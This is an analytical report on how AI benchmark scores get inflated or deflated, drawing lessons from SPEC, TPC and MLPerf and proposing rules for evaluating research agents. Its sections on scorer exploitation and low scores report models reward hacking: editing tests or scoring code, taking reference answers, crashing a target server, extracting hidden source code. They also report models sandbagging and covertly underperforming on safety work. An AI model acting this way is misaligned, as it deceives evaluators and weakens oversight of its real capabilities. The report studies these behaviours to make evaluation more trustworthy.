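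Memory was especially useful because many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and 59.4% of them, or about 82, had serious flaws. Some tests accept only a function with a particular name that the task never mentions, which a model that has memorized the original fix can supply. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge would be unlikely to score above 84%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced the parameter the tests required. If memory explains all 31, contamination added about 6 percentage points to its score. Flawed tests also lowered scores, so the net error could have been in either direction and probably differed between models.

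OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited those tasks as well, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its recommendation (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% has passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests accept incomplete fixes. These tasks make up about 4% of the benchmark by one of OpenAI's counts and 9% by the other, so they could explain between two fifths and nine tenths of the 10.3 points above 70%. Contamination may explain some of the rest, although OpenAI found it to be rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified. Models clearly improved a great deal in those eight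 months, but the 57-point rise is not a sound basis for calculating a rate of progress.

Filters that search training data for test items miss some of them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that paraphrased items get past filters that match text. It also notes that information can leak from a test even when no test items are in the training data, if a developer repeatedly checks scores on the same test. Each check lets the developer keep whatever happens to suit that test.

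### Models that exploit the scorer

A model can also raise its score during the test by reward hacking, or exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. NIST reports that METR caught models doing this on software development and AI research tasks. Some changed the tests or the scoring code, and others obtained the answer the scorer compared theirs against.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the records of its past evaluations for similar behaviour. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that models succeeded by cheating in about 0.3% of runs on each of two public benchmarks, one of them SWE-bench Verified. The figure was 4.8% on an internal cybersecurity test, where models cheated by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the specified flaw. These figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed cases.

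Rates this low would hardly affect most results, but cheating on long tasks can distort results much more, because a benchmark has so few long tasks. METR (2026) found this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

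| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, that is over 16 months of progress. Even the cautious method can be wrong, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. METR considered none of the three figures robust and relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

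*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found attempts at cheating, successful or not, in every model it checked. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and believes no successful cheating has affected its published results. Asking the models would not have been enough, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

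If models cheat more as they improve, and evaluators miss a constant share of the cheating, progress will look faster than it is. AISI found no clear trend in cheating with capability. But NIST cites an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. The experiment used versions of benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, so its rates may not carry over to ordinary tests. A weak model may also fail to find a way to cheat.

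### Publishing the best of many attempts

A developer can inflate a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and the test's random errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the ten scores then has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being too high. On average, it is about 4.6 points too high (1.54 standard deviations).

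| Versions tested | Average inflation, in standard deviations | With errors of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few versions, so a limit of ten per company would still allow a large effect.

The 27 in the table comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before it released Llama 4. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. One copy got a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between.

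Arena, which runs the site, replied that the confidence intervals of the two ratings overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but choosing the best of many results tends to select one that noise has raised. The intervals of about ±21 points imply random errors with a standard deviation of almost 11. If 27 equally good versions had independent errors of that size, the highest rating would be about 21 points too high on average.

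Arena puts the effect much lower, at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the bias disappears as people cast fresh votes on the released model. It also fairly objects that the large gains Singh and colleagues found in a simulation depend on a spread of scores they chose arbitrarily. The paper also reports the simulation's results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, and Arena was defending its own site.

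Arena also argues that private testing helps companies find their best models, which is a good thing. The calculation above left this out by assuming that all versions were equally good. If their true quality also varies, then on average the share of the winner's lead that is due to luck is

σ² / (σ² + τ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the test's errors and τ that of the true differences in quality. With both at 3 points, the best of ten versions scores about 6.5 points above the average version, and half of that lead is real. Testing the winner again on new questions would show which half. Arena gets new questions every day, whereas a company that reruns a fixed benchmark mostly gets the same lucky match between model and questions.

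Similar versions also tend to be lucky on the same questions, which leaves less to gain from choosing among them. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions can require the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the average inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In one family of models, Yang and Chen estimated ρ at 0.46 or 0.92, depending on whether they treated single questions or whole subjects as the source of chance. The 4.6 points would become 3.4 or 1.3, respectively. An outsider who sees only the published score can't work out the right correction, because it depends on both the number of hidden versions and their similarity.

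Even without such selection, many published differences are too small to mean anything. Yang and Chen analyzed 394 claims that one model was better than the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that 391 lacked statistical support. Readers often can't see this from the score alone. In *BetterBench* (2024), Reuel, Hardy and colleagues assessed 24 benchmarks and found that most didn't report the statistical significance of their results.

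The same arithmetic applies to acceleration estimates, and it can make them too low as well as too high. METR published the full range of its analyses of Anthropic's progress, but a company that ran the same analyses in private could publish only the lowest or highest result, and every number in its report would be correct.

The version a company tests may also differ from the one it sells. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its listed Llama 4 model was customized to please human voters. SPEC has dealt with a similar problem in its processor tests, where Intel had tuned a compiler too narrowly to one of the test programs.

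### A sponsor that owns the test

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for FrontierMath and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was holding back. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the sponsorship and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Even then, Epoch AI didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see the answers. Many of the mathematicians who contributed didn't know about the arrangement.

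The held-back problems can be used to check whether OpenAI's access inflated its scores. On the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. Epoch AI notes that neither difference is statistically significant. Similarly, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 hardest-tier problems, and that five of those eight were among the 20 OpenAI never had.

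If the scores were inflated, the results would have been better on the problems OpenAI had, so the hardest tier gives no sign of inflation. The check isn't very sensitive, though. By a rough calculation, the 10-point difference on the easier tiers has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so it is consistent with no inflation or quite a lot. A sponsor can also benefit without training on the answers, for example by using the problems to choose between versions of a model. The late disclosure was also harmful, because readers of OpenAI's first results didn't know the company had the solutions.

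### Weak baselines

Claims that AI beats people, or that progress is twice as fast, compare a score with a baseline, so a low baseline can inflate them as effectively as a high score. With RE-Bench, a company could have quoted only the two-hour comparison, which favoured the AI agents, without reporting any false numbers. TasteVal's baseline instead makes the models look slightly worse, because it uses the best human attempt at each problem, which is also selected from many.

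Reuel and colleagues list 46 criteria for a good benchmark, one of which is that it states a level of human performance. That level means little unless readers also know who the people were, how long they had, what tools they could use and whether they had a reason to try hard.

When a company compares its new models with its earlier ones, the earlier models' scores can come out too low, a possibility METR raised about Anthropic. This can happen without any intent to mislead if, for instance, the company tests its old models with the crude software of their day and its new ones with better tools.

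### When inflation looks like acceleration

Constant score inflation doesn't distort an acceleration estimate. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on an index and gaming adds 5 points to every score. The scores are all too high, but the measured growth is still 10 points a year. If gaming instead adds nothing in the first two years and 5 points in the third, measured growth rises from 10 points a year to 15, and the company's progress appears to have accelerated by a factor of 1.5.

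How fast gaming grows therefore matters more than how much of it there is. Epoch AI suggests that scores on different benchmarks may rise together because companies work on each area separately, for example by buying training data for it. A company that doubled its spending on such data might see its index scores rise faster even if AI contributed nothing to its research. The opposite can happen when evaluators clean up a contaminated test, because the next model then seems to have improved less than it did.

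### Scores that are too low

Scores can also understate what a model can do. The usual cause is weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools, time, computing power or fine-tuning. Zou and colleagues found that a poor scaffold alone can lower a score considerably. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's results for its own models differed from Epoch AI's, though each result can be correct for the conditions of its test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or more computing power, or tested on a different subset of the problems.

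Limited budgets can also make scores too low. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task when it estimated their time horizons in cybersecurity, and says that this understates what the leading models can do. If newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones, a fixed limit lowers their scores more and makes progress look slower than it is. A model may also solve problems in a second run that it failed in the first. GPT-5 Pro solved six of FrontierMath's 48 hardest problems in each of two runs but eight in the two combined.

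Models can also score below their ability. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, notes that researchers have shown developers can program models to do badly on chosen tests, a practice called "sandbagging". In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models did worse on some safety research than on comparable work and did not disclose this. Such behaviour makes it harder to argue that a model is safe because it scored badly, since a model that didn't try may get the same low score as one that can't do the task.

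Evaluators can correct for weak elicitation by trying harder, but they never know how much capability they are still missing. A low score therefore shows only that nobody has yet got the model to do the task. If checks find no cheating, a high score shows that the model can do the task under the test's conditions.

### Who gains from which error

High scores help a company attract customers and investors. Eriksson and colleagues, who reviewed about 110 studies, describe benchmarks as central to how companies release and market their models. They also point out that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk. A low score can save a company money and time if it is near such a legal limit or an acceleration threshold in its own safety policy, so the same company can have reasons to want both high and low scores.

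Developers' recorded behaviour is good evidence of the upward pull on scores. Meta tested 27 versions and had a specially customized one listed, and Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power for a high score on ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning. OpenAI also publicly discredited two benchmarks on which its own models did well, which is some evidence against the pull. But it lost little by giving up the first, SWE-bench Verified, because top scores there had risen only six points in six months and a high score no longer set a model apart.

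There is less evidence of pressure toward low scores. The clearest case is Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its February staff survey, though carelessness would explain it equally well. Google DeepMind's two statements about acceleration, one in a safety report and one in an interview, are also consistent with such pressure, but they could both be true.

Anthropic volunteered for stricter treatment when it announced in November that it had met its threshold, but this is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. METR had just published its own estimate of a twofold acceleration, so a denial would have been awkward. Anthropic also made the statement in a securities filing, and investors may welcome news that a company's progress is speeding up.

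There is good evidence that companies push scores up for publicity, but only suggestive evidence that they let scores come out low on safety evaluations. This may be partly because outsiders can detect inflated scores more easily. Meta's private versions left traces on a public website, while an evaluation that stopped before anyone found the right prompt leaves none. Acceleration thresholds are also so new that companies have had few chances to avoid one.

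People outside the companies also have interests. A group that wants governments to act on AI risk may find a high acceleration estimate more useful than a low one, and an evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason not to annoy it.

Comparing how a company tests the same model for different purposes would be a better check on its behaviour than guessing at its motives. If the company uses a large budget and its best scaffold for a product launch, but a small budget and a basic scaffold for a risk assessment, the difference is evidence of bias, whatever the reason. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified for both purposes, so an inflated score would also have brought its model closer to one of the company's own risk levels. When a company uses the same result in its advertising and its safety report, its incentives to raise and lower the score at least partly cancel out.

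## Rules on what counts as a fair result

A benchmark's owner has to decide which ways of raising a score are acceptable, preferably before anyone has a result to defend. Computer makers pick compiler settings and AI developers write prompts and scaffolds, and much of that work also helps outside the test, so the owner can't just forbid tuning. SPEC and the TPC both learned that they needed such rules from vendors who had raised their scores without breaking any written rule.

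### The trouble with matrix300

One of the ten programs in SPEC's first suite, matrix300, only multiplied matrices. About 99% of its running time went on a single line of code, according to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement. Several companies therefore bought or developed compilers (programs that turn source code into machine instructions) that made this line faster. Their technique, cache blocking, reorders the arithmetic so that the processor finishes with each small block of numbers while it is still in fast cache memory, instead of repeatedly fetching the same numbers from main memory.

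On one IBM workstation, the improved compiler made matrix300 more than nine times as fast but had essentially no effect on eight of the other nine programs. The workstation then ran matrix300 about 730 times as fast as SPEC's baseline machine, and the other programs only about 30 to 140 times as fast. SPEC's overall score was the geometric mean of these ten ratios, so a ninefold gain on one program raised the score by about 25% (9^(1/10) ≈ 1.25). The machine looked that much faster to buyers, although they would have noticed no difference in most of their work.

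Case, in the September 1992 article *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, did not consider this cheating. Cache blocking is a legitimate optimization that helps many programs, but matrix300 gave it too much weight. SPEC responded by dropping matrix300 and doubling the number of programs to twenty, fourteen of them for floating-point arithmetic. Adding programs only reduces the problem, because a ninefold gain on one of fourteen still raises the score by 17%. SPEC also moved all input data into separate files. The data for matrix300 had been part of the program text, so an aggressive compiler could have worked out most of the answer before the timed run began.

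SPEC's replacement for its 1989 benchmark suite lowered the floating-point score of IBM's POWERstation 560 by 40%, compared with 17% for Sun's SPARCstation 2. Many vendors kept quoting their 1989 scores because those were higher. SPEC now limits this by refusing new results for an old processor suite six months after announcing its replacement.

### The ban on benchmark specials

The TPC's test case came in April 1993, when the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option called discrete transactions to its database solely to raise scores on the TPC-A benchmark. According to Tech Monitor's summary of the Standish report, the option bypassed many of the database's safeguards for keeping data consistent and kept just enough of them to run TPC-A.

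Oracle replied that it had followed the letter of the rules, and it had a point. As Shanley explains, the TPC required vendors to test commercially available software, and the option was part of Oracle's commercial product. Nothing stopped a vendor from including a component in its product that only its benchmark team would switch on.

*Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating* (2007), a blog post by someone then at the computer maker DEC, says DEC pushed hard for a ban because nobody there could think of a real application that could use Oracle's option. DEC also added features to its own database because of TPC benchmarks, some of them with narrow uses, but it required that some class of real applications be able to benefit. The post compares benchmarking to motor racing, where "if something is open to interpretation you interpret it to your benefit" until somebody goes too far and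 the rules change. DEC had interests on both sides, since Tech Monitor lists it among the hardware makers whose published results used Oracle's option.

In September 1993, the TPC passed its ban on "benchmark specials", which improve benchmark results but not real-world performance or pricing. The ban took effect the following June. Oracle withdrew its results by October 1994 instead of testing the option against the new rule, and the TPC never decided whether the option was a benchmark special.

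To identify a special, reviewers use eight questions from the specification of TPC-C, a later benchmark that measures how many orders a system processes per minute (TPC, 2010). They ask whether the feature is available, documented and supported, whether restrictions make it useless outside the benchmark, and whether it fits poorly into the rest of the product. They also ask whether it exploits the benchmark's simplicity, whether the vendor discourages customers from using it, whether it takes unusual expertise, and whether its price is odd. The last question is who uses it or is likely to. No single answer decides the matter, and reviewers need only a "clear preponderance" of evidence. This makes the rule hard to evade, but a vendor can't be sure in advance how reviewers will weigh the answers.

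### What a SPEC result claims

SPEC's rules for its 2026 processor suites are more specific. SPEC treats a published result as an observation, a declaration and a claim about methods.

A SPEC result reports the times a tester measured when running SPEC's programs, and the tester must describe the test conditions in full. The 52 programs are divided into four suites. Testers may run each program two or three times, and SPEC's software uses the slower of two times or the median of three.

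A tester who publishes a result also declares that other people can get the same performance, apart from small variations between runs. Other people must be able to obtain the same components, which must have documentation, support and names customers would recognize. For example, SPEC says a result would not comply if it depended on a compiler that exists only inside the vendor, has only a code name and often generates incorrect code.

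The third part is a claim that the methods behind the performance are mature. They must produce correct code for programs beyond the benchmarks, and the vendor must recommend them for such programs. SPEC excludes "prototype", "experimental" and "research" methods. A vendor may publish a figure that does not meet these rules if it clearly labels the figure an estimate. Chip designers need such estimates because they plan products years before the hardware exists.

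### SPEC's four tests

SPEC calls a performance method a "benchmark special" if it is tuned so narrowly to one of its benchmark programs that it wouldn't reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. SPEC ruled against an Intel compiler for such tuning under earlier rules. The 2026 rules contain four tests for identifying a benchmark special.

- Test A shows that a method is a special. It applies if the method recognizes SPEC's programs by name or some other marker, if the compiler contains parts of their code or data, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC program.
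- Test B shows that a method is not a special. The method must speed up at least one independently written, real-world piece of code by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the method switched on and off.
- Test C lists signs that a method is a special, such as preconditions so specific that a real program would hardly ever meet them.
- Test D lists signs that it isn't, such as gains on very different pieces of code, or acceptance of the method into a community-run compiler.

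SPEC classifies tests A and B as objective and tests C and D as subjective. Reviewers use the subjective tests only when the objective ones conflict or are inconclusive.

| | Gain on real code shown (B) | No such gain shown |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the benchmark shown (A) | Judge by C and D | Benchmark special |
| No such dependence shown | Not a special | Judge by C and D |

SPEC's committee also reserves the right to review borderline cases. Vendors may try many combinations of settings and keep those that give the best score. This practice, which SPEC calls flag mining, is an exception to test A that matters for AI.

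Under test B, a program that takes 100 seconds without the method must have a median time of less than about 98.3 seconds with it. The test is easy to apply but doesn't compare the gain on real code with the gain on the benchmark. An optimization that makes a SPEC program 40% faster and a single real program 2% faster would pass, unless someone also showed that it depended on the benchmark. Cache blocking would pass easily, since it helps many programs that do a lot of matrix arithmetic. So the 2026 tests would not have corrected the inflated matrix300 scores, and SPEC would still have had to change the suite.

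### Base and peak

SPEC deals with some legitimate tuning by publishing two scores. For the base score, the tester must use the same compiler and settings for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language, apart from a few approved exceptions for settings a program needs to run. The tester may not use feedback from trial runs, or settings that make the compiler assume something that might be false for other valid programs. For the peak score, the tester may choose the settings for each program separately and use feedback from trial runs on practice data.

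Base results are meant for users who want speed but won't tune every program, and peak results are for those who will. Testers must report base results, but peak results are optional. The gap between the two gives readers some idea of how much the extra tuning helped. The IBM workstation's compiler used special settings for matrix300 and one other program, so under today's rules its result could count only as peak.

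### How MLPerf limits tuning

MLPerf has a closed and an open division, which differ in how much entrants may change the benchmark's model. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, closed entrants must use the same model as the reference implementation, so that hardware and software can be compared like for like. Open entrants may retrain the model or use a different one. For training tests, closed entrants may rewrite the reference program for their own system, but it must stay mathematically equivalent.

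The closed division also restricts hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the number of examples a model processes between updates. MLPerf can't fix all of them, because a large system needs different values from a small one. But searching for the best values takes a lot of computing, so unrestricted tuning would favour the richest entrants. In one test from MLPerf's 5.1 training round, AMD could adjust three hyperparameters. Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction*, about an earlier round, lists the optimizer (the rule for updating the model) among the hyperparameters that must match the reference.

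During the review after submission, MLPerf lets entrants adopt a rival's hyperparameters and submit again, provided that they change nothing else, so an entrant that finds better values doesn't keep the advantage for long. Entrants must declare this borrowing by a deadline. Borrowing improved several results in the first two rounds, which suggests that some of the original differences came from tuning skill and not from the computers.

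MLPerf also checks for results that are too good. It records how many passes through the training data its reference implementation needs to reach the target accuracy. If a closed submission needs fewer, the cause is probably luck or a change that the rules don't allow. Dell describes the reference figure as a limit that a valid submission must not beat. MLCommons has also adjusted such results by scaling the time up to the reference number of passes. For example, if the reference needs 40 passes and a submission finishes in 36 passes and 90 minutes, the adjusted time is 100 minutes.

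AlgoPerf, another MLCommons benchmark, comes closer to testing research because it scores new training methods. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes AlgoPerf's aim as measuring speed-ups that come only from better training algorithms. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which sets out AlgoPerf's rules, argues that MLPerf's open division can't isolate these speed-ups. Entrants in that division may use any amount of hardware and a different method for every task, so nobody can tell whether a speed-up comes from a better algorithm, more computation or tuning to one task.

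AlgoPerf fixes the hardware and requires one method for all tasks. Under one version of the rules, an entrant gets 20 tuning trials per task. To set the accuracy targets, the organizers ran 200 trials of each of four standard methods on every task. They then repeated the best combination 20 times and took the median, so a single lucky run wouldn't set the target.

The paper also discusses hidden tuning, in which a researcher adjusts a method for months and then presents it as needing hardly any adjustment. According to the paper, this does no harm if the method also works on new tasks, so AlgoPerf's rules focus on varied tasks, limits on adaptation and, possibly, randomly generated variations that entrants haven't seen. This seems more practical than trying to reconstruct everything an entrant did beforehand.

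### What a TPC disclosure report contains

SPEC and MLPerf both require testers to describe their systems, but the TPC's full disclosure report is unusually detailed. Any public reference to a TPC-C result must give the throughput, the price per unit of throughput and the date the system is available. The report includes an auditor's letter and must contain enough detail for someone else to rebuild the test. It must be available to the public when the vendor announces the result.

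The table lists some of its contents, with possible equivalents for a research agent.

| In a TPC-C disclosure report | For a research agent |
|---|---|
| Every setting changed from the product's default | Prompts, tools and model settings |
| Code of the test application | Code of the scaffold |
| Diagrams of the tested and the priced system, with the differences | Differences between the tested model and the one in use |
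| Size and layout of the database at the start | Files, data and internet access at the start |
| Average, 90th-percentile and maximum response times | Scores and costs of all attempts, not only the average |
| Graph of throughput over time | Score after each hour or each dollar spent |
| Lost connections and help from operators | Crashes, restarts and help from people |
| Price of the whole system | Cost of all attempts, including discarded ones |

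An average score can hide how often an agent fails. An agent that scores 50 on every attempt has the same average as one that scores 100 half the time and 0 otherwise, but a company that can easily pick out the good attempts would get much more from the second.

The TPC also asks for "fidelity and candor" in reporting anomalies that its rules don't cover. That is hard to enforce, but evaluators of AI need it even more, because no list of required items will include everything an agent might do.

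### Rules for research agents

Consortium rules mostly protect buyers from inflated scores. Acceleration estimates can also be too low, so evaluators need to change some of the rules before adopting them.

SPEC's base and peak scores can be adapted to AI models as a score with a common scaffold and a score with the best elicitation available. For the base score, every model gets the same tools, instructions and budget. For the peak score, the developer may use whatever scaffold and prompts suit its model, but should use one set-up for all tasks, as in AlgoPerf. SPEC makes the peak score optional, but a safety evaluation should require both, because the risk depends on what a model can do when people use it well. Comparisons over time must not mix the two. If an old model has a base score of 40 and a peak score of 45, and a new one scores 50 and 65, the improvement is 10 points on base or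 20 on peak. A company that subtracts the old model's base score from the new model's peak score would report 25.

MLPerf's borrowing rule would also help with elicitation. If a model scores higher with a rival's scaffold than with its developer's own, the developer's score understated what the model can do. Letting each company rerun its model with the others' scaffolds would reveal this with little extra work, at least where the companies are willing to share them.

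A fixed budget should cover everything an agent can use: time, computing power for experiments, tokens and the number of attempts. Otherwise a developer could run a thousand copies of the agent for eight hours and still meet an eight-hour limit. Evaluators should also test at more than one budget, because the ranking of people and agents on RE-Bench changed with the time allowed. For the best-elicitation score, they should keep raising the budget until the score stops improving or the money runs out, and report which happened.

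Held-out tasks serve the same purpose as SPEC's independent real-world programs. The developer should freeze the model and scaffold before the evaluator chooses the tasks. If a full set of new tasks is too expensive, evaluators can change the data, the starting code or the goal of existing tasks. SPEC made a similar but much simpler change when it moved its input data out of the program text.

Evaluators should register all attempts in advance, with the model version, scaffold, budget, number of runs and main measure. SPEC already stops testers from reporting the best of several repeated runs by requiring the median of three or the worse of two. If random errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of three equally good runs is on average 2.5 points too high. The median has no such bias, and the worse of two is on average 1.7 points too low, so testers who skip the third run slightly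 lower their expected score. Registration matters more for AI than for processors because research agents vary more from run to run. Developers should be free to experiment, but readers should know how many other results there were besides the one chosen.

The consortia's rules have no exact counterpart to disclosure of related training. A developer should state whether it trained the model on tasks of the same kind as the test and, if so, roughly how many, and whether the people who wrote those tasks knew the test. Companies that do not want rivals to learn this could tell the evaluator in confidence and publish only a short description.

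Transcripts record what an agent wrote and did, and correspond to the code and result logs that MLPerf requires with a submission. Readers can use transcripts to check for reward hacking and see how much help the agent had. But publishing them reveals the tasks, which then can't be held out again. A reasonable compromise is to give reviewers every transcript immediately, publish a random sample, and publish the rest when the evaluator retires the tasks.

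SPEC's requirement that methods be mature and generally available should not apply to evaluations for risk thresholds. It protects customers from paying for performance they can't get, but a laboratory can speed up its research with a model it never sells and a scaffold its staff finished last week. An evaluation limited to released products would leave out the systems most likely to accelerate research. Reproducibility then has to mean only that an evaluator with access can repeat the result. SPEC's practice of labelling estimates is still worth copying for figures a company produces too quickly to follow the rules.

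### The four tests on three cases

Test B needs a different margin for research agents. Suppose an agent's result on a task varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 20%. With ten runs with the method and ten without it, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 9%, so a gain of 1.75% would be too small to detect. For that gain to exceed two standard errors, evaluators would need over 1,000 runs of each kind, which would cost almost $600,000 at TasteVal's average of $282 per model run. A margin of perhaps 20%, or an average over many tasks, would be more realistic.

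Suppose an engineer tunes a scaffold on the test tasks. After reading transcripts of failed attempts, the engineer adds an instruction to save a working version before every large change, and a rule that applies a particular learning rate whenever a file with a certain name appears. The learning-rate rule fails test A because it depends on a file name specific to the benchmark, and it would be useless elsewhere. The instruction to save a working version is ordinary good practice. Evaluators can test it by removing it and running the agent on unrelated research tasks. If results get worse, the instruction passes test B, even though the engineer got the idea from the test tasks.

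Applied to research agents, SPEC's exception for flag mining would let an engineer try fifty scaffolds on the test tasks and keep the best. That is too lenient, because scores are noisy and the best of fifty probably got its score partly by luck. Evaluators can allow this tuning if they take the final score from held-out tasks. If tuning raises the score from 40 to 52 on the familiar tasks and from 40 to 49 on new ones of similar difficulty, the result to report is 49.

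*Training on similar tasks.* The model that practised on ten thousand exercises in speeding up training scripts passes Test A if its training data are clean. It almost certainly passes Test B too, because it will get better at speeding up some real script. Yet its score may still greatly overstate its general research ability, much as a matrix300 score overstated the general speed of IBM's workstation.

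A ratio would be more informative than a pass:

transfer = (gain on new kinds of research task) / (gain on the benchmark)

A transfer of 0.9 and a transfer of 0.1 would both pass test B if the evaluators measured the gains precisely enough. The ratio makes sense only if the two sets of tasks use comparable scales, and it is unreliable when the gain on the benchmark is small. Training also doesn't become unfair below any obvious value. But the ratio would at least help readers see whether a higher score meant better research or mostly better test performance.

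A prompt might tell the agent that it has eight hours and should keep the last half hour for checking. This seems fair because real research also has deadlines, and evaluators could confirm that the information helps on other timed work. People who take the same test should get the same information. It would be unfair to tell the agent that the scorer examines only the first 1,000 images, because a researcher wouldn't know this and the agent could use it to skip work. Stating the time limit can still distort an acceleration estimate if the company tells its new model the limit but didn't tell its old one.

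### Where the tests give no answer

SPEC's tests assume that a performance method is a separate part that reviewers can switch on and off and whose source code they can read. Prompts and scaffolds mostly fit this description, but the effects of training don't. Nobody can remove the 10,000 exercises from a finished model and run it again. To apply test B properly, the developer would have to train a second model the same way but without those exercises, which would be extremely expensive for a leading model. It could instead train small models with and without the exercises, or compare versions of the leading model from before and after them, but neither would show exactly what the exercises did to the final model.

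Test A has a similar problem. A reviewer can search a compiler for SPEC's code, but a model can memorize a solution without storing it as readable text. When the model gives the right answer, reviewers often can't tell whether it remembered the answer, reasoned its way there, or did some of both. A model could also learn to recognize a benchmark and behave differently on it without any developer intending it. SPEC's rules treat a method that recognizes the benchmark as a special. SPEC usually responds by asking the vendor to make the optimization more general, but there is no simple equivalent for behavior that emerged in training.

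Even the requirement of independent code is hard to meet for language models. A public program that SPEC had no part in writing is independent enough for judging a compiler, but a language model has probably seen it in training. Evaluators of trained models therefore have to judge the score instead of the method. They can check whether the score holds up on tasks written after training ended. If they can't find out, they should report that the developer used related training and that its effect is unknown.

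The 46 criteria of Reuel and colleagues cover the design and documentation of AI benchmarks, but not how developers may prepare for them. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent. This criterion is broader than SPEC's definition of a special, and under it Oracle could not have defended itself by citing the letter of the rules. It suits the behaviour of models during a test, because they find loopholes that nobody thought to forbid. It works less well for developers preparing a model, because they can't always know what an evaluator intends, whereas a vendor can measure a 1.75% gain before submitting anything. Using written tests for developers' preparation and NIST's criterion for the model's behaviour during the test would probably work better than using either alone.

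## Peer review, audits and access for outside evaluators

Somebody has to check that vendors follow the rules about fair results. At SPEC, other members do most of the checking. MLPerf combines review by rivals with software checks and a few audits. The TPC doesn't let a vendor announce a TPC-C result until an auditor has approved it.

### SPEC's honest tester

A vendor that wants a processor result on SPEC's website runs the test on its own machine. It has to use SPEC's software, which times the programs and compares their output with the expected answers. It also has to run a SPEC program that records how the machine is set up. The vendor then sends the resulting files to the committee in charge of the benchmark, whose members have about two weeks to look for forbidden settings, missing details and times that seem too good.

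Most reviewers work for the vendor's competitors, though SPEC (2024) also lets universities and other nonprofit associates take part. When SPEC releases a new benchmark, only organizations that have submitted results join an initial 24-hour review, presumably so that nobody sees rivals' scores without showing their own. Members support the review process with annual dues and their employees' time, and each organization on the steering committee must commit the equivalent of at least one full-time engineer.

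In the rules for its 2026 processor suites, SPEC says that it has no independent auditors and assumes the tester is honest. Review is optional, since vendors may publish results elsewhere if they follow the same rules. SPEC can rely on trust because vendors must use components that customers can obtain, so a rival who doubts a score can buy the machine and repeat the test. SPEC is stricter about energy figures, for which testers must use independent measuring equipment and pass checks on voltage and temperature.

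Reviewers see the vendor's files but not the machine, so they can miss anything the files leave out. If a vendor tested fifty nominally identical processors and reported only the fastest, the files might look perfect, and buyers would discover the problem only when they got lower scores. Rivals also have little reason to object to a trick they all use.

### MLPerf's software checks and audits

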